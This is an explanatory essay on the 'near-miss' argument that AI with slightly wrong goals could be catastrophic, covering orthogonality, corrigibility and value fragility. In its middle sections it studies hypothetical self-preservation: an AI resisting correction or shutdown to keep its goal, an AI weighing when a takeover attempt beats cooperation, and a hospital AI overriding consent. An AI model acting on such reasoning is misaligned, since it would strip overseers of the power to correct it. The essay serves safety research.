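# Slightly wrong goals and strong optimization: the near-miss argument for AI catastrophe

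## The argument from arbitrary goals and the argument from slightly wrong goals

According to the near-miss argument, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe even if its designers come close to giving it the right goals, because a goal only slightly different from what people value becomes dangerous when a system pursues it with enough intelligence and power. The argument belongs to AI alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It differs from the more familiar argument that a very intelligent machine could have any goal, and so might well have one hostile to human life.

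Both arguments have roots in the 1960s. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself and so leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most later writing on the subject is about that condition.

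Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, boil the familiar argument down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

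Here, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms people in almost every domain, and an existential risk is roughly a risk of human extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with possible minds anywhere on the plane. An agent's final goals are the things it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence he meant, roughly, skill at working out how to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. Chess computers, for example, differ enormously in strength but all have the same goal. Bostrom's own examples of possible goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. The "more or less" presumably allows for paradoxical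 cases, like a very intelligent agent whose goal is to be stupid.

Müller and Cannon reject the argument because they think an AI with enough general intelligence to escape human control should also be able to reflect on its goals. But even if both premises are true, little follows from them.

### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible. If it is true, a superintelligence could have the final goal of making paperclips, but also that of curing diseases or doing whatever a wise and kind person would do. So the two premises support an existential risk only in the sense that nobody has ruled one out.

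Only a minute fraction of possible goals leave room for human life, so a superintelligence whose goal was drawn at random would almost certainly have one of the others. The name of the orthogonality thesis encourages people to reason as if goals were drawn this way, because many read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". But engineers build a system for a purpose, test it and throw away the versions that do the wrong thing. One comparison in the literature on AI risk is with guns, which can fire at almost anything, though this is hardly a reason to expect that people will be unable to aim them.

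Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made a similar complaint about the classic arguments in an online question-and-answer session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He thought the orthogonality thesis was correct as its defenders usually state it, but nowhere near sufficient to show a high level of risk, although many presentations treated it as nearly sufficient. He added that a change to a system during training commonly affects both what it can do and what it is trying to do, so its goals and capabilities develop together. A capable system can still have the wrong goal. Garfinkel guessed that a minus sign in the right place in the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might produce a fairly capable program that tries to lose. But if AI progress is gradual, he found it hard to imagine that developers would learn to build a world-destroying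 paperclip maximizer before they learned to make decent use of methods that teach a system its goals from human judgments.

This seems right to me as far as it goes.

 

Developers have every reason to aim for goals people like, and some ability to succeed, but how accurate they have to be remains open. If only a very narrow set of goals is good enough for a superintelligence, then ordinary engineering skill may produce a goal that is close to a good one and still bad. Much pessimism about AI rests on the belief that the set of good enough goals is about this narrow. That belief is often unstated, and people credit the orthogonality thesis with conclusions that actually depend on it.

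### The argument from slightly wrong goals

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) named and summarized the newer argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He called it the Misspecified Goal Argument. According to this argument, very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are "even slightly misspecified" the systems will become adversaries. When a reader asked for a citation, Shah replied that he had looked briefly and had not found a good one. He had met the argument mostly in conversation, and by default he assumed it was the main worry of people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. He wrote to clarify the argument, not to attack it, and said he accepted it on the condition that the AI has goals.

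An article in Skeptic similarly claims that if designers misspecify an AI's goals "even in small ways", the result will probably be active conflict with people, not just a difference of opinion. Its reason is that goals tend to end up open-ended, and a system that capably pursues an open-ended goal will rank plans for acquiring resources very highly, since resources help with almost anything.

Garfinkel, who was sceptical of the old arguments, made a related point when someone in the same session asked him whether they had an "intuitive core" that was correct. He answered that if AI systems are more powerful than people and have different goals, people could not stop them from doing unwanted things, and that it might be hard to rule out "subtle but extremely important divergences" in those goals. He thought this intuition had some merit, but he did not know whether anyone could turn it into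 a rigorous argument that works. His questioner thought that any argument about AI risk still needed the orthogonality thesis as one of several premises.

A divergence between two goals can be "subtle but extremely important" because a small difference between the goals can lead to an enormous difference between the futures that result from pursuing them.

### Goals, optimization and Goodhart's law

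Garfinkel says that an agent has the **goal** of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of the agent as trying to do X. By this definition, people have the goals of avoiding pain and supporting their families, and a chess program has the goal of winning. A machine can have a goal in this sense without being conscious or containing an explicit formula for the goal.

Shah adds that a system looks as if it is pursuing a goal only if we can use the goal to predict what it will do in circumstances it has never met. He illustrates this with two programs for tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a giant table of stored moves. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anybody. Only the first looks as if it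 is trying to win. Shah thinks arguments about AI risk depend on predictions of this sort, for example that an AI told to fetch coffee will resist shutdown because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

The near-miss argument also requires a long-term consequentialist goal, which is a goal about how the world turns out over a long period, not a rule about which actions to take. An example is "keep the town clean for the next century", as opposed to the rule "do not drop litter".

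**Optimization** is a search for the options that rank highest by some standard. A navigation app optimizes when it compares routes and picks the fastest. Optimization gets stronger as the search covers more options and as it accepts only those closer to the top of the ranking.

A **proxy** is an imperfect stand-in for what someone actually cares about, the true value. Exam scores are a proxy for learning. **Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure normally tracking a target tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure. Schools under strong pressure over exam results drill their pupils in exam technique, and the scores then become a worse guide to what the pupils know.

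A toy calculation shows how considering more plans can cause damage even when the goal stays the same. Suppose a school has ten hours to fill and chooses the plan with the highest exam score. An hour of teaching adds one unit of learning and one point to the score, while an hour of drilling adds two points and no learning. If the school considers only how many hours to teach, the plan with the highest score is also the one with the most learning, at ten points and ten units. If it also considers drilling, the plan with the highest score is ten hours of drilling, which adds twenty points and no learning.

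But suppose drilling adds only 0.9 points an hour. Then the top-scoring plan is again ten hours of teaching, however widely the school searches, and the flaw in the exam does no harm. Goodhart's law is only a tendency, and whether a flawed measure leads to disaster depends on which options exist and how the measure and the true value trade off across them.

**Value fragility** is the corresponding claim about whole systems of values. It implies that if two value systems, A and B, differ even slightly, a future intensely optimized for A will be quite low in value according to B, far below the best possible future by B's standards. The idea goes back to a 2009 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

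Slightly different goals may diverge only when they are pursued intensely. Some people think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, others to the extent that the person gets what they want. In ordinary life, much the same things are good on both views, such as medicine and friendship. The views differ at the extremes, where the most pleasant possible life might be a permanent drugged bliss that hardly anyone wants. The paperclip maximizer is a misleading picture of value fragility because paperclips are nothing like what people value, so even a half-hearted effort to fill the world with them produces little that people care about. Intuitions from that case do not automatically carry over to an AI whose values are nearly right.

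### The five premises

In these terms, the argument has five premises. This division is the reference's own reconstruction, and neither Shah nor Garfinkel presents the argument this way.

1. **Error.** A powerful AI will have goals at least slightly different from what people value.
2. **Persistence.** The AI will not correct that difference by itself as it becomes more capable.
3. **Hard optimization.** The AI will search a very wide range of outcomes for those its goals rank highest.
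4. **Control.** The AI will decide the outcome, and people will be unable to correct it.
5. **Fragility.** If an agent optimizes the future hard for slightly wrong values, that future is worth very little by the right ones.

The conclusion that the future will be worth very little by the right values follows from the premises. Error and Persistence imply that the AI will still have slightly wrong goals when it is fully capable. Given Hard optimization, it will look for the outcomes at the very top of its ranking, and given Control, the outcome it picks will happen. The future will therefore have been optimized hard for slightly wrong values, and Fragility says that such a future is worth very little.

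The conclusion does not follow if any one premise is removed. If Error is false, the AI has the right goals. If Persistence is false, it starts with the wrong goals but corrects them. Hard optimization is false if the AI settles for a familiar, fairly good plan, because it then never reaches the strange options at the top of its ranking. Control is false if the AI is corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown even though its goals are imperfect. If Fragility is false, people get a future somewhat worse than the best one, which they might reasonably accept.

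The argument requires all five premises, so moderate doubt about each one leaves substantial doubt about the whole. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full set about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). The total risk from AI also includes other routes to disaster, such as an AI whose goals are badly wrong.

The argument can also go wrong by using "slightly" in different senses in Error and Fragility. It works only if the same size of difference makes both premises true. If any difference counts, however tiny, Error is close to certain, because no engineering process is perfect. But Fragility then has to hold for tiny differences too, which is a very strong claim. Fragility is easier to believe for larger differences, but a defender of the argument then has to show that the AI's goals will be off by that much.

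A commenter on Shah's post suggested why people might build a system that optimizes hard. Some people pursue goals, and people can probably build artificial agents that pursue goals better than they do. Some will be tempted to build them, and the most obvious defence for everyone else is to build their own. If nobody knows by then how to specify the right goals, or how to hold such agents off by other means, the world will head towards the wrong goals. This makes Hard optimization a prediction about competition between people. Shah agreed with the reasoning but thought it allowed solutions other than giving a goal-directed AI exactly the right goal.

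The orthogonality thesis has a smaller role here than in the two-premise argument. It bears on Persistence, which requires that an AI can become very intelligent and still keep a wrong goal. But that goal is close to human values, so the argument doesn't need the claim that a superintelligence might care only about sand. Persistence is also partly a prediction that an AI will keep its wrong goal, and the orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that it could.

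### Two outcomes called catastrophe

Writers on AI use "catastrophe" for at least two outcomes. In one, people lose their lives or their power to decide what happens to them. In the other, the long-run future is worth very little compared with what it could have been. Müller and Cannon draw a different distinction, between existential risks and the wider class of catastrophic risks, which includes very large and lasting damage that the species might survive.

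The two outcomes can come apart. Imagine an AI with excellent values that takes charge of the world without asking anyone. People have lost their power, and the future may still be very good. Or imagine an AI that keeps everyone on Earth safe and comfortable while it turns the rest of the reachable universe into something pointless. Nobody dies, and nearly all of the possible value is gone. The five premises lead to a future of little value. Loss of power is already in the argument as the premise Control, and human extinction would take a further step, since an AI with nearly human values might rank futures full of living people very highly. ("Near miss" also has another use, in an essay on the site Reducing Suffering, for the worry that an almost-right AI might cause more suffering than one with unrelated goals.)

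Value fragility directly affects how good a future under the AI's control would be. It affects whether the AI tries to take control less directly, through how much the AI values a future that people run. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and a future that people run at *s*. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt has an expected value of *p*, so the AI prefers an attempt to cooperation whenever *p* is greater than *s*. An AI that is nearly certain to succeed gains from trying even when *s* is 0.99, so fragility doesn't affect its decision. When takeover is difficult, the decision depends heavily on *s*. Almost any risk of failure deters the AI if *s* is 0.99, while a one-in-ten chance of success is worth taking if *s* is 0.05.

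Value fragility could push *s* down to that level, because it applies to the AI's values as well as to human values. If people optimize the future hard for human values, an AI with slightly different values may find the result nearly worthless. The calculation leaves out any reluctance the AI has to deceive or harm people. An AI with strong enough rules against doing so might not attempt a takeover, however likely it was to succeed.

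## A superintelligence that could notice its goal is wrong

Persistence is the premise that an AI will not correct slightly wrong goals by itself. An obvious reason to doubt it is that a very intelligent AI would notice the error. Suppose an AI runs a country's hospitals. Its designers wanted it to care about patients as a good doctor does, and they nearly succeeded. It wants patients to have long, healthy lives without pain, but it doesn't care whether they agree to their treatment. It has read every medical ethics textbook, can explain how its goal differs from a good doctor's, and can predict which of its plans would horrify people.

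The AI could notice the difference without wanting to remove it. It might see the difference as a mistake in its goal, or only as a fact about doctors.

### Three strengths of orthogonality

How much of the orthogonality thesis does Persistence need? Three claims are easy to run together:

- (a) Any goal can go with any level of intelligence.
- (b) Some disastrous goal can go with high intelligence.
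- (c) A slightly wrong goal can survive at high intelligence.

Here, a goal "goes with" a level of intelligence if an agent that intelligent could have the goal and keep it. Claim (a) is Bostrom's thesis without the qualifier "more or less".

The familiar two-premise argument needs only (b). In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Leonard Dung notes that arguments for existential risk assume a superintelligence could have bad goals, and that this assumption may be weaker than the orthogonality thesis.

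Persistence depends on (c), because if no slightly wrong goal could survive at high intelligence, the hospital AI would end up caring about consent. Whether some other superintelligence could devote itself to counting sand makes no difference to the patients, so Persistence doesn't depend on (a).

Claim (a) implies (c), since slightly wrong goals are among the goals that (a) covers, but (c) doesn't imply (a). Suppose every sufficiently intelligent agent gives up counting sand because it finds it pointless, while agents that care about health but not consent keep their goals. Then (c) is true and (a) is false.

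Claim (b) can also be true while (c) is false, if very intelligent agents repair goals that are nearly right but keep goals that are badly wrong. The table shows what follows from four possible patterns.

| What very intelligent agents do | (a) Any goal | (b) Some disastrous goal | (c) A slightly wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever goal they have | True | True | True |
| Drop trivial goals and keep the rest | False | True | True |
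| Repair nearly right goals and keep badly wrong ones | False | True | False |
| Always arrive at the right values | False | False | False |

The last row shows that the near-miss argument still depends partly on orthogonality. If enough intelligence always led to the right values, the hospital AI would correct its goal, and both the near-miss argument and the older one would fail.

This would have to happen in time, however. One commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, imagined an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go. It destroys all life, fills the galaxies with supercomputers, and some 30 million years later stops to reflect that Go doesn't matter after all. (The commenter didn't think reflection would have this effect, but wanted to show that it might come too late.)

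The right values would also have to be ones that people share. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls a possibility Bostrom discussed. If the true morality is to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence acting on it would replace human brains with matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Such an AI would be morally correct, but its goals would be very different from what people value.

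### Would reflection find the error?

Müller and Cannon's objection to the two-premise argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence, is skill at reaching a given goal. General intelligence is the broad ability that people have, which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding which battles matter and may choose to lose one. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for the general intelligence that an AI would need to escape human control.

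Their reason is that a chess program is harmless as long as it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it has to take a wider view, for example by realizing that it cannot win if someone turns it off. An adult playing chess with a small child also takes a wider view when they decide to lose so that both of them enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realize it must stay on to win could not also realize that losing is sometimes better. They imagine a greatly improved Go program. Believers in AI risk seem to think this program could conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that killing them would be bad or that some things are more important than Go, a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

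Even if they are right about the Go program, the hospital AI can have nearly all of the supposedly forbidden thoughts and act on them. It already thinks that stabbing people is bad because it hurts them, that some goals are better than others, and that Go is not the most important thing in the world. Its goal also seems consistent. So the hospital AI can keep its goal while having the thoughts that would show the Go program that Go is an absurd thing to live for.

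To defeat (c), reflection would have to distinguish the right values from others that closely resemble them. Müller and Cannon don't argue that it can, and disagreement among thoughtful people about how far a doctor may override a patient gives some reason to doubt it. Another commenter on their paper similarly suggested that, in the game with the child, a parent who takes the wider view might play to win because the child needs to learn how hard the world is.

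In a more direct reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can do. He considers it an open question how often the superintelligence would do so. But he expects it to change those goals rarely or never, except in some special situations, because its only standard for comparing goals is its current goal.

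When the hospital AI considers whether to start caring about consent, for example, it compares the two choices by how well they lead to longer, healthier lives with less pain. If it cared about consent, some patients would refuse treatment and die sooner, so it decides against the change. This tendency to protect one's final goal is called goal integrity, and it applies to a nearly right goal as well as to a strange one like making paperclips.

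Häggström also thinks Müller and Cannon's phrase "accessible to an AI" is ambiguous when applied to thoughts. An AI may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. Intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is also false, and a Go program that rejects it is not making a mistake.

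The exceptions he allows involve other agents. In his example, a more powerful AI threatens to smash a paperclip maximizer unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees because it will get more paperclips that way.

An AI whose goal is nearly right might be much easier to persuade to accept correction. Suppose the hospital AI values a future shaped by its own goal at 1, one shaped by a good doctor's goal at *w*, and its own shutdown at 0. If it refuses correction, people will shut it down with probability *q*. By the same reasoning as for takeover, the AI prefers correction whenever *w* is greater than 1 − *q*. If *w* is 0.98, a 3 percent chance of shutdown is enough to make it prefer correction. If *w* is 0.05, the chance has to be above 95 percent. Goal integrity therefore gives the AI a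 strong reason to resist correction only if the two goals lead to very different futures, as Fragility predicts they will, so someone who doubts Fragility has some reason to doubt Persistence too.

The case for goal integrity also has a gap that matters more for nearly right goals. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that an agent that switched would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this answer is a bit circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

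It seems far-fetched that a goal of making paperclips would include such a clause. But many people want to be corrected when their values are mistaken, at least some of the time, and an AI that has acquired most human values may have acquired this desire too.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Intelligence seems to improve people's values, but this is weak evidence that it would improve a machine's. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. Those scientists had the same basic emotions as everyone else, though, and a machine may not. Even if intelligence does protect people from monstrous values, the scientists who rejected Nazism didn't agree about everything else, so the observation counts against (a) more than against (c).

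The philosopher Peter Railton, whose hypothesis Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, an AI with high general intelligence would probably also acquire moral abilities, and removing them might damage its other abilities.

Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care about what it ought to do. The orthogonality thesis allows this, because it separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. People do seem to revise their final goals, but Dung thinks the comparison may be misleading. If people's final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, then people don't revise them either.

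The hospital AI is a clear case of what Dung describes, since it understands the ethics of consent as well as anyone but is not motivated by it. But Railton's hypothesis is about what happens by default, so (c) could be true even if he is right and most AI systems become more sensitive to ethical considerations as they grow more capable. Their errors would then tend to shrink, though showing that they disappear would take a further argument.

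The philosophical version of the countermodel requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves some probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

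Some of these views are popular on their own. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. These figures don't show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

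Dung argues that even if all of these views are true, they don't guarantee a moral superintelligence. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If someone writes excellent ethics papers but feels no pull to act on them, a strong internalist says this person isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because they use the word "ought" without fully meaning it. Likewise, if the hospital AI writes that treating people against their will is wrong and then does it anyway, the internalist concludes that it didn't sincerely judge the treatment to be wrong, but that conclusion doesn't protect the patients.

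Dung thinks a successful argument against the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn particular abilities. Current methods give some reason to doubt that it does. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers define, and it can become very good at collecting almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether designers could also use almost any reward to produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

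Perhaps they can't, because broad ability requires something like curiosity or an interest in other minds. Then (a) is false. But (c) is false only if broad ability requires exactly the right values, or at least leads to them. People already combine broad ability with many slightly different sets of values, so a requirement that strict would be surprising.

A commenter on Müller and Cannon's paper suggested a possibility between the two extremes. An agent rejects some goals after thinking about them and replaces them with goals that withstand scrutiny, but more than one set of goals might do so. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become more and more intelligent without either changing sides, because history, much more than logic, determined their loyalties. The commenter added that a very intelligent agent might use its intelligence like a lawyer, to defend the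 values it already has.

Häggström describes the same possibility geometrically, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent's changing goal traces a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a path can end at nearly every point in the space. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, all paths end at a single point. Or there might be a moderate number of end points, each with a surrounding region from which paths lead to it. In that case (a) is false, and whether (c) is true depends on whether any end point is close to the right values without being right.

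### A nearly right agent that wants its errors fixed

None of these objections weakens (c) much, mainly because they concern agents that have no reason to want better values. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might make an AI kinder: kindness might be useful to it, an existing kind disposition might last, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They doubted that any of these would work without deliberate design. But a nearly right AI is the result of deliberate design, so their doubt applies less easily to it.

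In *Corrigibility*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2017) argues that some agents that are nearly right would want to correct their remaining errors. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If those are a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and the distortion may grow. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it can be confident that the overseer would like it to know them better. So it helps to improve its own understanding of them, and its successors start with a more accurate one.

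Christiano concludes that there is a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. In mathematics, a basin of attraction is a region from which everything moves towards the same place. An AI that starts anywhere in the basin ends up acceptable, so its designers don't need to give it exactly the right values. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than along a balance beam where any slip means a fall.

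This threatens the near-miss argument more than the argument from arbitrary goals. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care what its overseer would prefer, so it starts outside the basin and stays there. But the near-miss argument assumes that the designers came close, and the basin is meant to include close attempts. If it includes all of them, the third row of the table is correct, and a highly intelligent system could keep a disastrous goal but not a slightly wrong one.

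Whether a superintelligence notices its errors depends on the kind of error. The hospital AI's goal is health and the absence of pain, so a patient's complaint about forced treatment is at most an obstacle. If an AI's goal were instead to do what patients want, and it had wrongly concluded that they don't mind forced treatment, the complaint would be evidence that it had misunderstood its job. The two AIs might run the hospitals in the same way until the first complaint, after which only the second would want to change.

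Christiano himself accepts a close version of the near-miss argument for the AI that wants health. He writes that if an agent accepts correction only because this serves its long-term values, it and its overseer become adversaries when their values differ even slightly. He also warns about systems that are unsure what people want and try to infer it from their behaviour. If such a system's method of inference is slightly wrong, the error may persist however much evidence it gets, as when an AI treats every refusal as a symptom of anxiety and so learns nothing from more refusals.

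Christiano hopes for a different kind of agent, which acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference for an AI that people can correct. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because that is what the overseer wants at the time. He thinks the necessary knowledge is easy to acquire, since an agent doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they would object to being misled, and a more intelligent agent should predict this better. This reply works partly because the near-miss argument is about AI systems with long-term consequentialist goals, and an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences need not have such a goal.

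### Trouble with the basin

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) objects that the overseer's values may also be distorted. People give too much weight to the ideologies of their time and avoid arguments against their own moral beliefs. With powerful AI, they might also change their own minds in ways they don't understand. An AI that faithfully helps such people may help them towards a bad future. The overseer and AI together can end up with the right values only if there is a second basin, around what people would value if they made no mistakes. If that basin exists, it could also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, so corrigibility loses some of its advantage over that approach.

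One reader of Wei Dai's post guessed that the basin is very thick in some dimensions and very thin in others. If so, an AI would tend to correct some kinds of error but not others of the same size. The near-miss argument can still hold in that case, because the AI may correct most of its errors and keep one that it has no tendency to correct.

Jeremy Gillen's reply, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), examines the process that is meant to move an AI into the basin. Engineers test the AI, notice a problem, and fix it, perhaps with the AI's help. Gillen expects this to work well until they have fixed every problem their tests can reveal. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builder can fix leaks and reduce drag, but the ship also has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and preparing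 for that requires a theory of how storms differ from lakes.

Gillen thinks an AI's growth can bring out goals that were invisible when engineers tested it. Since then, the AI may have run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. He compares this to how people may follow habits that please their parents and teachers until they examine the habits and find that they don't endorse them. Or a person might seek the approval of an imagined mentor, and drift away as they learn to win arguments against the mentor in their head. In the same way, an AI might be sincerely helpful and have no idea that it will later change. Asking it to report its flaws would then be of limited use, since it can only guess at them, as the engineers do.

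Commenters asked why the AI couldn't flag a problem as it began to appear. One pointed out that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with growing suspicions. Gillen granted that this can happen and that an overseer could sometimes step in, but he expected many changes to be too quick or too messy for that. He considers it nearly certain that this way of developing AI will fail, based on working through possible designs for an intelligent machine and counting the hidden flaws that might pass every test. He acknowledges that looking for flaws in this way could make him overestimate the risk, and that his understanding of future AI has gaps. His argument explains how the basin could fail, but it is much weaker support for any estimate of how often it would.

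A simpler worry is that an agent's goal could change as the agent grows, even if it has no hidden goals. A commenter on Müller and Cannon's paper argued that unstable goals are probably the default, because keeping a goal fixed through repeated self-improvement is difficult. Goal integrity gives an agent a reason to preserve its goal, but the agent may not know how.

The original error might not last, but Persistence only requires that some difference from human values remains. A random change to a slightly wrong goal is far more likely to produce another wrong goal than the right one, and the same kind of change could spoil a goal that started out perfect. To defeat Persistence, changes have to move the goal towards the right values.

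Christiano expects some drift as AI systems become more powerful, and thinks a corrigible agent will keep correcting it. A toy model shows how drift and correction might interact. Suppose an AI starts with 8 units of error, and each self-improvement halves the existing error but adds 1 new unit. The error falls from 8 to 5, then to 3.5 and 2.75, and gradually approaches 2, so the AI never becomes fully right even though it corrects itself at every step. Whether 2 units of error are harmless depends on Fragility.

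Christiano adds the condition that the drift must not destroy corrigibility itself. Once that happened, the AI would start defending its errors. If each improvement has a 2 percent chance of destroying corrigibility, the chance that it happens at least once in 20 improvements is about a third.

It is therefore plausible that an AI with a fixed, slightly wrong long-term goal would keep that goal even after noticing the error, and Christiano and the pessimists mostly agree on this. It is much less plausible that an AI would persist in its error if it wants to do what its overseers want and has only misunderstood them. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle which kind of AI people will build, or how reliably the second kind would keep wanting to do what its overseers want as it became more capable.

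## A future that lacks one human value

If an AI keeps a slightly wrong goal, the damage depends on whether Fragility is true. Fragility is the premise that a future optimized hard for slightly wrong values is worth very little. Its best-known defence is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), in which he claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals, and the standards people use to revise them, reliably and in detail.

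Yudkowsky expected readers to find this narrow-minded. He answered that he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. But he thought such a galaxy would come about only if something wanted it and worked towards it. He expected a future not shaped by human values to be dull, and thought no one would mourn its loss.

### Boredom, reality and consciousness

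His main example is an AI that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach. Suppose the experience is a perfect evening with friends. Nobody suffers, and every repetition is exactly as good as the first because the evenings are identical.

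Another AI has a goal that includes the feelings people enjoy most but doesn't require those feelings to be about anything real. The AI fills the future with minds that feel they have made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, when they have done none of these things.

In the reverse case, the AI values everything people do except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he was not quite sure this was possible, because consciousness still confused him.

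He did not think that every omission would be this bad. A companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He thought that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future, but that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these qualities. Such aliens could presumably be worth befriending even if they had no sense of humour and no interest in music.

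Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly. The near-miss argument needs a claim like this, unless the AI's error happens to remove one of the few vital qualities.

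### From a missing value to a worthless future

The essay leaves most of its supporting argument to Yudkowsky's earlier writing, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Human value has many parts.
2. An AI that lacks one of them will produce it only when it helps with the others.
3. If the AI optimizes hard, it will therefore choose a future with little or none of the missing part.
4. For some parts, a future with little or none is worth almost nothing, however much it has of everything else.

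Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 if the missing value is useful for achieving the AI's goal. A commenter on *On the fragility of values*, a post that answers this kind of argument with a toy model, pointed out that the modern world produces enormous amounts of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. The reply was that industry mass-produces only a few of all the molecules that could exist. An AI that values happiness but not friendship might still let people keep their friends, since friends make people happy. But the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find a way to make people just as happy without friends, using fewer resources.

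Yudkowsky argued that an efficient AI would not need boredom to learn new things, because it would explore for as long as exploring was useful and then stop. Suppose it has a million evenings to fill. It might try 10,000 different kinds, decide that further trials were unlikely to beat the best so far, and repeat that one for the other 990,000. People want novelty even when they have no further use for it. On his account, evolution favoured exploration because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but the desire for novelty it gave us no longer depends on whether exploration helps.

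One reader objected that this works only for an AI without competitors. Among rivals in a changing world, an agent that stopped exploring would fall behind, so competition might preserve boredom. But competition would more obviously preserve research, and rival AI systems could keep inventing better mines and weapons forever without anyone finding it interesting.

### Adding and multiplying

Step 4 is an assumption about how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are five parts: pleasure, friendship, knowledge, freedom and variety. An AI divides 100 units of resources among them, and a future's score on each part is the square root of the number of units the AI gives it. A part that gets 25 units scores 5, and a part that gets 100 scores 10. The best plan gives each part 20 units. An AI whose goal omits variety gives 25 to each of the other four.

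If the scores add, the best plan is worth about 22.4 and the AI's plan is worth 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 0 = 20, so people lose about 11 percent of what they could have had. If the scores multiply, the best plan is worth about 1,789 and the AI's plan is worth 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 0 = 0.

The table also covers an AI that spends something on variety, but less than it spends on each of the other parts.

| Spending on variety, relative to each other part | Share of the best possible value if scores add | Share if scores multiply |
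|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 99% | 92% |
| A tenth | 95% | 52% |
| A hundredth | 92% | 17% |
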